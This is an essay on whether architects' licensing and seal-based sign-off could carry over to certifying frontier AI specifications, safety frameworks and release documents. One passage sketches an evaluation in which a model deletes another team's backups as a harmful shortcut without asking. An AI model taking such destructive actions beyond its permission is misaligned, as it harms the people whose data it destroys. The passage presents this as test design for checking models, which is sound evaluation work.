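# Licensed professional sign-off for AI system specifications: does the architect's model transfer to frontier AI?

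## How architects are licensed and what their seal certifies

An architect's licence, or registration, is legal permission that a public body gives to a named person and can withdraw. In the United States, a licensed architect certifies a building's drawings by signing them and adding a personal seal, and a public official checks them before construction may begin. Could the same arrangement certify the safety-relevant specifications of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, even though those specifications keep changing during training?

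Whether the architect's model transfers to frontier AI depends on details of building regulation that the phrase "sign-off" tends to obscure. The seal is one step among several, and it certifies less than a building's residents would probably assume. Other people are responsible for what it leaves out.

### Getting and keeping a licence

Every US state has a registration body, usually a board, which admits architects, keeps the register, writes the rules of conduct and hears complaints. The boards belong to the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which runs the common examination and drafts model legislation for states to adopt or adapt. Under the draft model law that NCARB (2020) put to its members, the governor appoints the board. Most of its members may be architects, but it must also have public members, who can never have been architects, married one or held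 a material financial interest in architectural services. Architects therefore largely judge their own profession, but through a state body with state powers.

A candidate must earn a degree, complete a period of supervised work and pass an examination. Most jurisdictions require the degree to come from an accredited programme, and 17 offer another route, according to AIA El Paso's *NCARB Certificate*. During the supervised period, the candidate records hours of specified tasks under a licensed architect. Building Design+Construction once reported an alternative route that required 7,480 hours, twice the normal number, which implies a normal requirement of 3,740 hours, or a little under two years of full-time work. The examination has six divisions, and every US jurisdiction requires it. In practice, people take far longer than these minimums. ArchCareersGuide's *NCARB by the Numbers 2026*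 (2026) reports that people licensed in 2025 had taken 12.3 years on average, and that those who finished the examination that year had spent two years on it.

These requirements all test what a person knows and can do when entering the profession. Continuing education is supposed to cover the decades afterwards, but few hours are required. The Rhode Island Board of Examination and Registration of Architects requires 12 hours a year in subjects such as structure, fire protection and building codes, and may refuse to renew the registration of an architect who falls short. In 2021, California required only five hours per two-year renewal cycle, all on access for disabled people. A committee of the California Architects Board (2021) concluded that this did not keep pace with current practice and proposed 12. A field whose methods change every few months would presumably need more continuing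 education than architecture does.

### Reserved work and reserved titles

In American states, a person without a licence may not use the title "architect" or do an architect's work. The New York State Education Department's guidelines include both restrictions. In California, a breach is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of $100 to $5,000, up to a year in a county jail, or both.

Some design work needs no licence. In California, this includes wood-frame residential buildings with up to four dwellings and no more than two storeys and a basement. NCARB's draft likewise exempts detached one- and two-family houses, certain farm buildings, and alterations that do not affect structure or life safety. Roughly, the law requires a licence where many people who never met the designer will depend on the work.

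The United Kingdom protects only the title. Under section 20 of the *Architects Act 1997*, only people on the register may practise under a name or title containing the word "architect", with exceptions for naval, landscape and golf-course architects. The *Title Protection Policy* of the Architects Registration Board (ARB), the UK regulator, explains that misuse is a criminal offence and that a company may put the word in its name only if an architect controls and manages all its architectural work. The ARB's *Reporting misuse of the title architect* notes that the regulator cannot investigate the use of "architecture" or "architectural", whereas California restricts those words too.

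Designing Buildings' *The Architects Act* notes that people who are not architects commonly design buildings in the UK. This is legal. British clients can tell from the title "architect" who has the qualifications, but they may hire someone else. The choice between the two models would matter a good deal for AI, because under the British model a developer could lawfully release a system whose specification no licensed person had signed.

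### One set of drawings, from first sketch to occupation

Under the International Building Code, which most US jurisdictions adopt in some form, the owner of a planned six-storey apartment block designates one licensed architect or engineer to lead the design. The City of Boise's *Registered Design Professional (304)* sets out this person's duty to review every document the consultants prepare and check that it fits the building as a whole. The owner also pays this person's fee.

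The design takes months, and an architect may legally seal only work over which he or she had responsible control during that time. California's statute, reprinted in the California Architects Board's *Responsible Control Within Design and Design-Build Firms* (2022), defines this as "that amount of control over the content of all architectural instruments of service" (drawings, specifications and the like) "during their preparation" that architects ordinarily exercise when "applying the required professional standard of care". Under NCARB's model law, quoted in O'Beirne's *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals* (2024), the architect holds "ultimate authority" over the design and has the "knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" the technical decisions behind the documents.

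Because of the phrase "during their preparation", a Rhode Island architect who reviews, or even corrects, documents that other people have already finished does not exercise responsible control. The architect neither controlled the content nor knew it in detail while those people were preparing it. The architect need not produce everything personally. The documents may include information from manufacturers, consultants and other sources that the architect reasonably trusts, as long as the architect has reviewed and coordinated it.

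States disagree about how involved an architect must be in work before sealing it. Since 2016, a tighter Virginia rule has required professionals to personally make each professional decision that could affect public health or safety, or approve it before anyone acts on it, and to be able to show afterwards how they exercised control. In 1997, Maryland's Court of Special Appeals held that an architect who reviewed and approved a drawing could stamp it without having supervised every aspect. Under that reading, a competent outsider can certify finished work, which Virginia's rule forbids. O'Beirne cites both the rule and the decision, but warns Maryland practitioners not to rely on a ruling that old.

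When the drawings are ready, the architect signs, dates and seals them. In Rhode Island the seal is a circle an inch and a half across with the architect's name and certificate number, and it may be electronic. The board lends the right to use it, so an architect who retires or loses the registration must return the stamp. An architect may also seal another registered architect's work after reviewing it and integrating it into his or her own, but must keep records of that review for at least five years.

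The sealed set goes to the local building department with a permit application. Under NCARB's draft, officials may accept architectural documents only if they carry the seal, and a permit based on unsealed documents is invalid. The official checks the drawings against the building code and decides whether they adequately describe a building that will comply once finished. The code contains the public rules on matters such as structural strength, fire resistance and escape routes. Officials often send back comments, and the architect then corrects the drawings and seals them again. NCARB expects the official to withhold the permit until this is done.

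The official's approval does not make the city responsible for the design. The *2018 Seattle Building Code* makes compliance the duty of the owner, the owner's agent and others responsible for the condition or the work, "and not of the City". The lead design professional is responsible for ensuring that the documents are complete, accurate and, "to the best of the design professional's knowledge", compliant with the code. By this stage both the designer and the official have checked the drawings against the code, but only the designer has put a professional licence at risk by doing so.

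During construction, the contractor is responsible for building what the drawings show and for doing it safely. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* requires the contractor, on completion, to certify in writing to the design professional that the work substantially follows the approved documents and to note the relevant deviations. The architect may also visit the site but does not watch all of the work. A rule proposed by the Mississippi State Board of Architecture describes visits at suitable intervals to determine that work is "proceeding generally in accordance with" the drawings. A change to the approved design normally needs revised documents and fresh approval. Public inspectors come at fixed stages, typically before concrete or plaster hides what they need to see. The City of Baltimore's *Scope and Administration*, the administrative chapter of its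 building code, follows the same order, from permits and construction documents through inspections to the occupancy permit, and provides for stop-work orders.

Nobody may move in until the building department issues a certificate of occupancy. In New Jersey, the person in charge of the work first reports to the construction official that the building is ready. The *New Jersey Administrative Code* requires this person to certify, "to the best of the responsible person's knowledge and belief", that the work substantially follows the code and the parts of the plans that the code governs, and to note any substantial deviations. The official then decides whether to allow occupation.

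### What the seal asserts

Under NCARB's draft and its commentary, an architect who seals a drawing claims to have been in charge of the content while it was being prepared, applied the required standard of care, and dealt appropriately with the applicable codes. The architect also claims to know all aspects of how the documents came about and to regard the set as complete enough to build from. The seal implies competence as well, because the rules of conduct forbid architects to take on work for which they and their consultants lack the education, training and experience.

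All these claims concern the documents and the architect's own conduct up to the day of sealing. The seal does not certify that the contractor followed the drawings, so the contractor and the person in charge of the work file their own certificates, and a public inspector examines the building.

An architect's seal also does not guarantee that the building will never fail. Rhode Island's architects must use reasonable care and the knowledge and skill "ordinarily applied by architects of good standing practicing in the same locality". Lawyers call this the customary standard of care, which requires an architect to do what competent members of the profession customarily do. If a building collapses in an earthquake stronger than the code provided for, an architect who followed the code with ordinary skill has still done everything the seal certifies. The other certificates in the chain are similarly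 limited, because the design professional in Seattle, the contractor in Massachusetts and the person in charge in New Jersey all certify to the best of their knowledge.

I think it is reasonable for architects to promise only this much, because no one could honestly promise that a building will never fail. But it means that most of what the seal certifies is defined elsewhere, in a written code and in settled ordinary practice. A legislature does not create either one by creating a licence, so anyone proposing a seal for AI specifications has to say where both would come from.

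### Why an engineer seals the structure

The apartment block will carry more than one professional's seal. Massachusetts lets architects do engineering only where it is incidental to the architecture, and sizing the columns of a six-storey building is hardly incidental. State laws reserve that work for engineers, much as they reserve architecture for architects. Local codes follow the same division. For example, a Missouri code in eCode360's *Construction Documents* requires the "appropriate registered design professional" to prepare, sign, seal and date each document.

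The division also follows from the idea of responsible control, which requires detailed professional knowledge of the work. Someone without the training to do load calculations can hardly have that knowledge of them, and so cannot honestly claim control over them. The structural engineer therefore seals the structural drawings, and the architect seals the architectural ones. The lead professional is responsible for making sure the drawings fit together, for instance by noticing that a ventilation duct on one sheet runs through a beam on another.

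Engineers' laws use the term "responsible charge" for the same relation between a signatory and the work. Alabama defines it as "direct control, personal supervision of, and legal responsibility for" the engineering, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. The engineers' national model rules, which O'Beirne reproduces, break it into conditions that the engineer must meet and document. The client must bring the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must supervise the work and contribute to it before it is complete, review the final version, and have the authority to change it and use that authority where necessary. In most states, however, engineers don't need a licence to work on their own employer's products, an exemption relevant to software companies.

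With a frontier model, the question of whether to divide sign-off among several professionals would come up early. The model's safety may depend on training methods, security and evaluation, and it is not obvious that one person could have detailed professional knowledge of all three. For buildings, several professionals each seal their own part of the design, and one person coordinates the whole.

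### Discipline, negligence claims and insurance

Plan stamping, the sealing of work that the signatory did not supervise, defeats the purpose of licensing more directly than any other offence. California can discipline architects for signing plans they neither prepared nor had under their responsible control, and separately for lending their name to someone evading the law. O'Beirne describes an engineer who had unlicensed staff apply his seal during a long absence, and a design professional who kept sealing documents for 18 months after letting a licence lapse. He also mentions a principal of an architecture firm who sealed deliverables for five to ten projects every week, and doubts that anyone could properly control so many. These anecdotes come from colleagues and an online forum, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

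New tools make it more tempting to stamp drawings without meaningful oversight. Zana Raybon, executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, calls that practice "a legal and ethical risk" and asks whether an engineer can truly review and approve something that an algorithm produced. Florida law holds the licensed engineer responsible however the work was produced. In principle, boards can check afterward whether the signatory oversaw the work. NCARB's draft would have architects keep records for five years that demonstrate their control of the work, and O'Beirne points out that a firm's time sheets may become evidence of how many hours the signatory spent on it.

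In Ireland, anyone may complain about a registered architect's conduct or competence, according to *What Does an Architect Do?*, a guide by RIAI, the country's architects' institute and registration body. NCARB's draft requires architects and firms to report misconduct they know of, including their own. The board can then summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and demand documents, and the accused architect has the right to a hearing and to review by a court. Grounds for discipline include work below the accepted standard of care, fraudulent billing, using another architect's seal, practising without a licence and refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

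In *Mr Nic Antony* (2025), a case before Britain's Architects Registration Board, a disciplinary panel of a legally qualified chair, an architect and a lay member sat on seven days in July 2025, with lawyers on both sides, and found Antony guilty of unacceptable professional conduct. In the Board's *Mr Cesare Samarani*, a case close to plan stamping, the committee found that an architect had shown a lack of integrity by allowing his registration number to be misused. It gave him a reprimand, the mildest order available.

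The British committee can reprimand an architect or impose a penalty of up to £2,500, or £5,000 where it finds both misconduct and serious incompetence, according to the law firm RPC. It can also suspend an architect for up to two years or erase the name from the register. Under the Architects Registration Board's *Sanctions guidance*, the aim is not to punish, and the committee may make no order even after a finding of guilt. American boards have a similar range under NCARB's draft, from reprimands and civil penalties to restriction, suspension and revocation. Revocation is more serious than erasure because it bars the architect from doing the work, while an architect erased by the ARB loses the title but may go on designing buildings under another description.

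A negligence claim is separate from discipline. The owner, or someone injured by the building, sues for money and must prove a failure of care and a loss that it caused. Discipline requires no loss, so an architect who stamps plans they did not supervise has committed an offence even if the building is sound. A disciplinary body may be unable to help the victim. Ireland's committee, for example, cannot award damages or order an architect to fix defective work. O'Beirne explains that the firm bears the contractual liability, while the individual who seals bears personal professional liability, possibly to members of the public as well as the client. Most firms agree to defend and indemnify employees who acted in good faith.

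Firms carry professional indemnity insurance, called professional liability insurance in the United States, which pays damages and legal costs up to the policy limit when somebody alleges negligence. It normally covers claims made during the policy period, even if the work is older. Policies commonly exclude guarantees that go beyond the ordinary standard of care, which gives architects one more reason to certify only to the best of their knowledge. Insurance provides money to compensate the injured party, but it also reduces the financial loss to the person whose carelessness caused the injury. However, neither the employer nor the insurer can protect an architect's licence from the licensing board. The licence is the only thing at stake that nobody else can lose in the signatory's place, so most of the deterrent effect of a personal signature must come from the risk of losing it.

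Anyone who wants to apply this system to AI has to consider six parts: the entry test, the code, the personal signature, the public permit, the inspection and the discipline. These parts can be separated. Britain, for example, restricts who may use the title "architect" but not who may do the work. An argument for one part therefore does not necessarily support the others.

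## What there is to sign in a frontier AI system

An architect's sealed drawings show a contractor what to build and an inspector what to check. No single document serves both purposes for a frontier AI system. Developers write some documents to set out what they want from a model and others to describe the model they produced. Between these two stages, they write a good deal of code that the public never sees.

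### How developers make a model

A language model predicts text using an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which nobody sets by hand. In initial training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict what comes next in a vast collection of text, code and images, while software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After weeks or months, the model can continue almost any document plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or decline dangerous requests.

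Developers shape a model's behaviour in post-training. They train it to imitate example conversations. People or other models also compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, an automatic grader scores the answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The main difference from construction is that a developer can only train for a behaviour and then test whether the model has acquired it, whereas a contractor can put a beam where the drawing shows one.

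Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a very large computer file, and software can compute a short fingerprint of it that would almost certainly differ if even one number in the file changed. A signatory could therefore say exactly which checkpoint they had examined. The developer tests promising checkpoints for skills, dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour, and releases one of them.

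People use a checkpoint together with a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation), safety filters, settings, and tools such as web search. A developer can change any of these other parts without changing the weights. In January 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt. The same month, it unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking on one setting, a mistake it corrected on 4 February. Developers also replace the model itself after release. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week because monitoring tools had detected more flagged content.

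One product name can cover several models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for Free and Go users but left the main GPT-6 for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. A certificate for "GPT-6" would have been ambiguous that day unless it identified a checkpoint, a system prompt and the settings.

European regulators define the model much more broadly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, quotes the European Commission's guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Everything the developer later builds from that run counts as the same model. A model in this sense lasts for years and would need repeated testing, whereas a checkpoint is easy to identify but may soon be out of date.

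### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. It looks like the natural counterpart of an architect's drawing, since it describes the intended product. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", but also describes it as a target and says it is not claiming that its models already behave this way perfectly.

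OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024) and a major update on 12 February 2025 (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Its release notes list four more revisions, on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions do not address. The last five revisions came in under 14 months, which is fast compared with building codes, which typically change every three years.

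OpenAI writes the Model Spec, and developers and users of its models give instructions within the boundaries it sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec also sets a fairly precise order of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, a user can explicitly override a user-level rule, and context can override a guideline.

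Not all of this concerns safety. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims. A licensing law would have to specify which clauses a signatory was accountable for.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is longer and looser. It was published on 21 January 2026 and covers the company's general-access Claude models but not some specialised ones. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at more than 35,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), over ten times the length of one of Claude's published system prompts. He also reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of such a document in late 2025, and that Anthropic then confirmed using the document in training. The public therefore could not read the specification when that model came out.

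The original constitution dates from May 2023. Anthropic replaced it partly because Claude struggled to apply its instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). The new one relies more on explained principles. It still keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Principles may guide a model better where no rule fits, but they make certification harder because a checker has less to measure.

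Authorship could also complicate sign-off. The byline of the constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) includes "several Claude models". A lead author might meet the architect's test of responsible control for the text, but would also need to show control over the models' contributions.

There is also no settled professional practice for writing specifications. Developers in many countries now publish behaviour specifications, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write them. A court that wanted to know what a competent specification writer customarily does could rely only on the practices of a few companies.

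### A line of a drawing and a clause of the Model Spec

Suppose a structural drawing for a six-storey apartment block specifies an "8-inch slab, #5 bars at 12 inches on centre, each way" for one floor. A #5 bar is a steel rod five-eighths of an inch thick, with a cross-section of about 0.31 square inches. A foot-wide strip of the slab has a cross-section of 8 × 12 = 96 square inches and one bar running along it, so steel makes up about 0.32% of the cross-section in each direction. The American concrete code generally requires at least 0.18% in such a slab to control cracking. A checker can do this calculation, and the longer one for the loads, before anyone pours concrete. On site, an inspector can measure the bars and their spacing with a tape and compare any error with a published tolerance.

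A root-level rule in the October 2026 Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), requires the model to assume that any side effects it causes are real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. A checker could set up a thousand tasks on an isolated computer, such as one where the model has to free up disk space and the quickest way is to delete another team's backups. Half the tasks would contain hints that the task is an exercise. The checker could count how often the model takes harmful shortcuts like this without asking, and see whether the hints make them more common.

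That would be real evidence, but less conclusive than the inspector's tape measurement. If the model never failed in a thousand independent trials, the checker could say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of tasks drawn in the same way, but users will bring other tasks. The clause also sets no acceptable failure rate, and someone has to decide which consequences count as side effects. OpenAI's guidance for agents, added in September 2025, includes minimising and disclosing irreversible actions. This helps a little because whether a deletion is reversible is a question of fact.

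The Spec contains many worked examples, which could narrow the room for interpretation. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases, where two honest checkers would be most likely to disagree.

### Training specifications

The instructions that produce the model could be called its training specification. They consist of the data mix and its filters, the example conversations, the reward rules, and the graders. Companies may not keep all of this in one document. Much of it is code and configuration files, which makes it far more exact than any behaviour specification.

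The two connect in training. Azar reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data and to rank Claude's responses. In a simple version of such ranking, a grader model compares two answers to the same request against the written principles, and its choice determines the reward. A reviewer with access could check that the grader picks the answer that asks before deleting backups, or that a filter removed certain virology papers from the data. A qualified person could honestly sign statements like these about the training process, but the statements would not establish how the finished model behaves.

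Research engineers write these materials, and the leading commercial developers keep most of them secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process, provide that documentation to regulators on request, and publish a summary of the training content. An outside signatory would need much more than the public summary, so the company would have to be willing to share confidential material.

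### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. It describes a process that the developer applies to successive models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, Anthropic's framework was at version 2.2, OpenAI's at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0.

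Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds in their frameworks. The developer defines a dangerous ability, tests for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it. Eight of the twelve named conditions under which they would halt development. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at this threshold, and during development as well at the higher "Critical" threshold.

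"Meaningful" leaves a lot to judgement. In its example framework, METR proposes a more precise threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two evaluators could still choose different challenges, but they would be estimating the same quantity.

The example also specifies when to test. A developer would run lighter evaluations each time the effective computing power used in training doubled, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools. It would run a full assessment before release and, for the most capable models on the market, generally every six months. A signatory could certify that the company carried out these steps on time, much as an auditor does. But the company wrote the steps itself, whereas an architect's drawings have to meet a code that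 neither the architect nor the owner can amend.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Documents about a particular finished model come at or near its release. A system card describes the model, the tests its developer ran and the results, so it is more like a survey of a completed building than an architect's drawing. The developer writes the card, sometimes with contributions from outside evaluators, and normally publishes it. METR's survey quotes a finding from early 2025 in which OpenAI judged that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

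Developers do not revise these cards on a common schedule, and some releases get no full card of their own. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the card for o3 because both products used the same underlying model. That may have been reasonable, but it meant judging that the two products were similar enough to share a card, and a signatory would be answerable for judgements like that.

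Risk reports are broader. They assess the danger from a developer's models, sometimes including models that only its own staff use. A safety case goes further, setting out a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and railways have long written them. Under METR's example framework, a developer would do something close to this in its report on each model. It would compare the measured risk with its risk tiers, allow a margin for uncertainty, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

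When people hear that an expert has "signed off" on an AI system, most probably imagine a safety case. Signing one would be a larger commitment than sealing a building design, because an architect claims to have taken ordinary professional care over the design, while the signatory of a safety case would be endorsing a conclusion about how a finished system will behave.

### What the law requires in December 2026

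California's SB 53 and the EU's rules are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out who has to comply. The table combines that account with the provisions on release documents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those who train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, on broadly similar terms to California's | Those who train a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deploy it in the EU, unless regulators grant a waiver |
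| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and comply with it | Required, in more detail than in California | Code signatories must write one and give it to regulators |
| Release documents | Public transparency report; large developers add risk assessments | Broadly similar to California's | Model report to regulators |
| Behaviour specification | Not required | Not required | Part of the model report |

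The EU Code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Code is the only one of the three that covers behaviour specifications. Signatories must tell regulators which principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and what its system prompt contains, but they need not publish all of this.

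The laws also differ on how exact a framework must be. The Code requires risk tiers that are "measurable". SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, so the developer can choose vague ones. Once the developer has published its framework, though, California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Large developers must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

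These penalties fall on the company. Neither California nor the EU requires a licensed individual to certify any of the documents, and a developer can release a model without waiting for an official to approve them.

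## The case for licensing the people who sign

The people who train a frontier model, test it and approve its release have no professional licence to lose. Since at least 2019, a few computer scientists, lawyers and engineers have argued that some of them should be licensed. Companies exist partly to shield individuals from liability, and someone who risks only the company's money will probably take less care than someone a licensing board could bar from the work. The proposals differ mainly in how many people they would license.

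### The AI Architect

The proposal closest to the architect's regime comes from Ní Fhaoláin and Hines at University College Dublin. Their 2020 paper, *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, asks whether a new regulated professional, the AI Architect, could "certify" AI products much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. A company would need the certificate to put a "Trustworthy AI" stamp on a product. Engineers who object to a company's plans currently have few options, but the company could less easily ignore them if it needed their certificate.

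They also argued that a profession can amend its own code faster than a legislature can amend a statute. That is probably true, but even a professional code may change too slowly for specifications that developers revise several times a year.

NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, developed the idea into a fairly complete regime. They use "AI Architect" as a working title and draw more on solicitors than on architects, but most of the regime's elements are familiar from building. Legislation would reserve the title for members of the profession, set up a regulatory body to admit and discipline them, and require one of them to sign off certain AI systems. Other programmers and researchers would not need a licence. The proposal is stricter than British law on architects, because a system that needed a signature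 could not lawfully go ahead without one.

The AI Architect would oversee work during the project as well as sign at the end. NiFhaolain and colleagues map the stages of a machine-learning project for organisations that develop and deploy a system and for those that only deploy one, and they give the AI Architect tasks in both cases. These tasks, which include ensuring that someone has examined the datasets properly and that the team has followed best practice, come close to an architect's responsible control.

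The AI Architect would also oversee substantive changes to the system or to the setting where it operates. The proposal does not define "substantive", and the definition would matter a lot at a frontier developer. If an edit to a system prompt, like the one that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, is a substantive change, the company needs a signatory available almost constantly. If it is not, someone has to decide which prompt edits are too small to count as substantive.

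An AI Architect's statutory duties would override the employer's instructions. NiFhaolain and colleagues compare this to the position of an in-house solicitor, who in effect has the employer as an only client but must put the public interest first when the two conflict. An employer that dismissed an AI Architect for following those duties could face a claim for wrongful dismissal. This protection might be weak in practice, but an internal ethics lead has less, since the company can rewrite its ethics guidelines or abolish the post.

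Discipline and negligence claims would work much as they do for building architects. The regulatory body could bring proceedings for misconduct, and in the worst cases a court could strike the AI Architect off the register. Injured people could sue separately, and the AI Architect's compulsory indemnity insurance would pay them even if the AI Architect could not. In both kinds of case, the AI Architect would have to justify their decisions to other experts.

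Companies would dislike the expense. NiFhaolain and colleagues reply that drug companies treat regulation as a cost of doing business. They would begin with government procurement, so at first only systems sold to the state would need an AI Architect. This is sensible because a government can set conditions on its own purchases long before it is ready to regulate a whole market. They also suggest comparing projects with and without an AI Architect to see whether human rights breaches became less common.

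Their empirical evidence is a survey of professions Ireland already regulates. They took the Irish entries from a European Commission database, which lists 229 regulated professions, and found that 69 require indemnity insurance. They then sorted the 69 by what a careless practitioner could damage, and all of them fell under health, safety or rights.

The survey shows little more than that Ireland often requires professionals to carry insurance where their mistakes can seriously harm other people, as AI developers' mistakes plainly can. More than 30 of the 69 entries are medical specialties, which the database counts separately. "Rights" includes property rights, so the category covers letting agents, and it is hard to think of a skilled occupation that would fall outside all three headings. NiFhaolain and colleagues did not sort the other 160 professions, which might have fitted the headings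 just as well. The survey also has no data on outcomes, so it cannot show whether regulating any of these professions reduced harm.

### Licensing everyone who builds commercial AI

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes licensing everyone who builds commercial AI products, whether or not they sign anything. Engineers would complete accredited training and follow a mandatory code. A federal board would admit them, and disciplinary tribunals could fine them, suspend them or revoke their licences.

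Sharma begins with the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Hundreds appeared within months, and hospitals used some on patients. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing or predicting the disease from chest scans and found none fit for clinical use. She blames basic errors in training and testing, along with the decision to market such tools at all. Under her proposal, errors like these would count as malpractice.

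Customers cannot judge the quality of an AI system by looking at it, any more than patients can judge a pill. Regulators find it difficult too, because governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Legislatures already let doctors decide when a patient needs a stent and when a bypass, and Sharma argues that AI engineers should set their own technical standards in the same way. Her argument assumes that nobody else knows enough to write detailed rules and keep them current, not that engineers are especially virtuous.

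Sharma is also concerned about harm to people who never chose the product. When a bridge collapses, it hurts the people on it rather than the city officials who commissioned it. A company that will not bear the full cost of an accident has too little reason to prevent it. Courts have gradually allowed some third parties to sue professionals for malpractice, and Sharma would extend that liability to AI engineers. In return, the engineers would be judged by the customary standard of care, which protects someone who followed a respectable school of thought even if the result was bad.

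Sharma's most relevant example for sign-off is the Hyatt Regency disaster. In 1981, walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people after an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change. The engineer argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part of the work, but a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for the whole structure. Sharma thinks an AI profession could adopt the same rule, making whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

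Making one licensed person answer for a frontier model would stop people in a large team from blaming one another. But that person would also answer for specialist work they could not have checked in detail. A frontier laboratory would probably have to divide sign-off among specialists, as building projects do, with separate seals for areas such as security and evaluations.

### Why one engineer's refusal is not enough

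Sharma also expects a licence to help engineers resist their employers. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would be malpractice. If the profession prohibited releasing highly capable models for anyone to download, she argues, Meta could not make its engineers release one. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to ask for anything reckless.

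Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, explain why this might need a licence instead of relying on individual employees to refuse. In their example, a developer discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make the tool perform worse. If the developer refuses to continue, the company can hire someone else, so the developer loses a job and the applicants gain nothing. Each developer therefore does best to carry on, even if they would all prefer that nobody built the tool. Strümke and her colleagues report that developers have often asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs over problems like this.

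If a licence is mandatory, the company cannot solve its problem by hiring someone else, because any replacement has to follow the same code and could also lose their licence. The company therefore has to fix the tool or abandon it. Strümke and colleagues would require a licence for all developers of medium- and high-risk systems.

The argument is good, but it assumes that two competent professionals would read the code the same way. A replacement will also refuse to sign if the code bans training on a particular kind of data, but if it only requires the system to be "safe", the company can look for someone who interprets that more loosely. The AI Architect proposal has a similar weakness, since a company that dislikes one AI Architect's judgement could try to find another. Both proposals therefore need much more exact rules than those in most of today's behaviour specifications.

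### Can there be a profession without a blueprint?

Critics object that architects work from drawings, while AI engineers have no blueprint and often cannot say why a model behaves as it does. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, answers that other professions manage without a blueprint. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and accountants had to work out how to treat cryptocurrency as they went along. She argues that a profession can start by forbidding the worst practices and add detail later. Her example of detailed standards is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. She also points to standards that AI already has, such as tests for bias in a dataset, and complains that some people build models without understanding the basic statistics. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that the field agrees on enough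 for a professional standard of care. Sharma takes that lack of agreement as a reason to create the profession.

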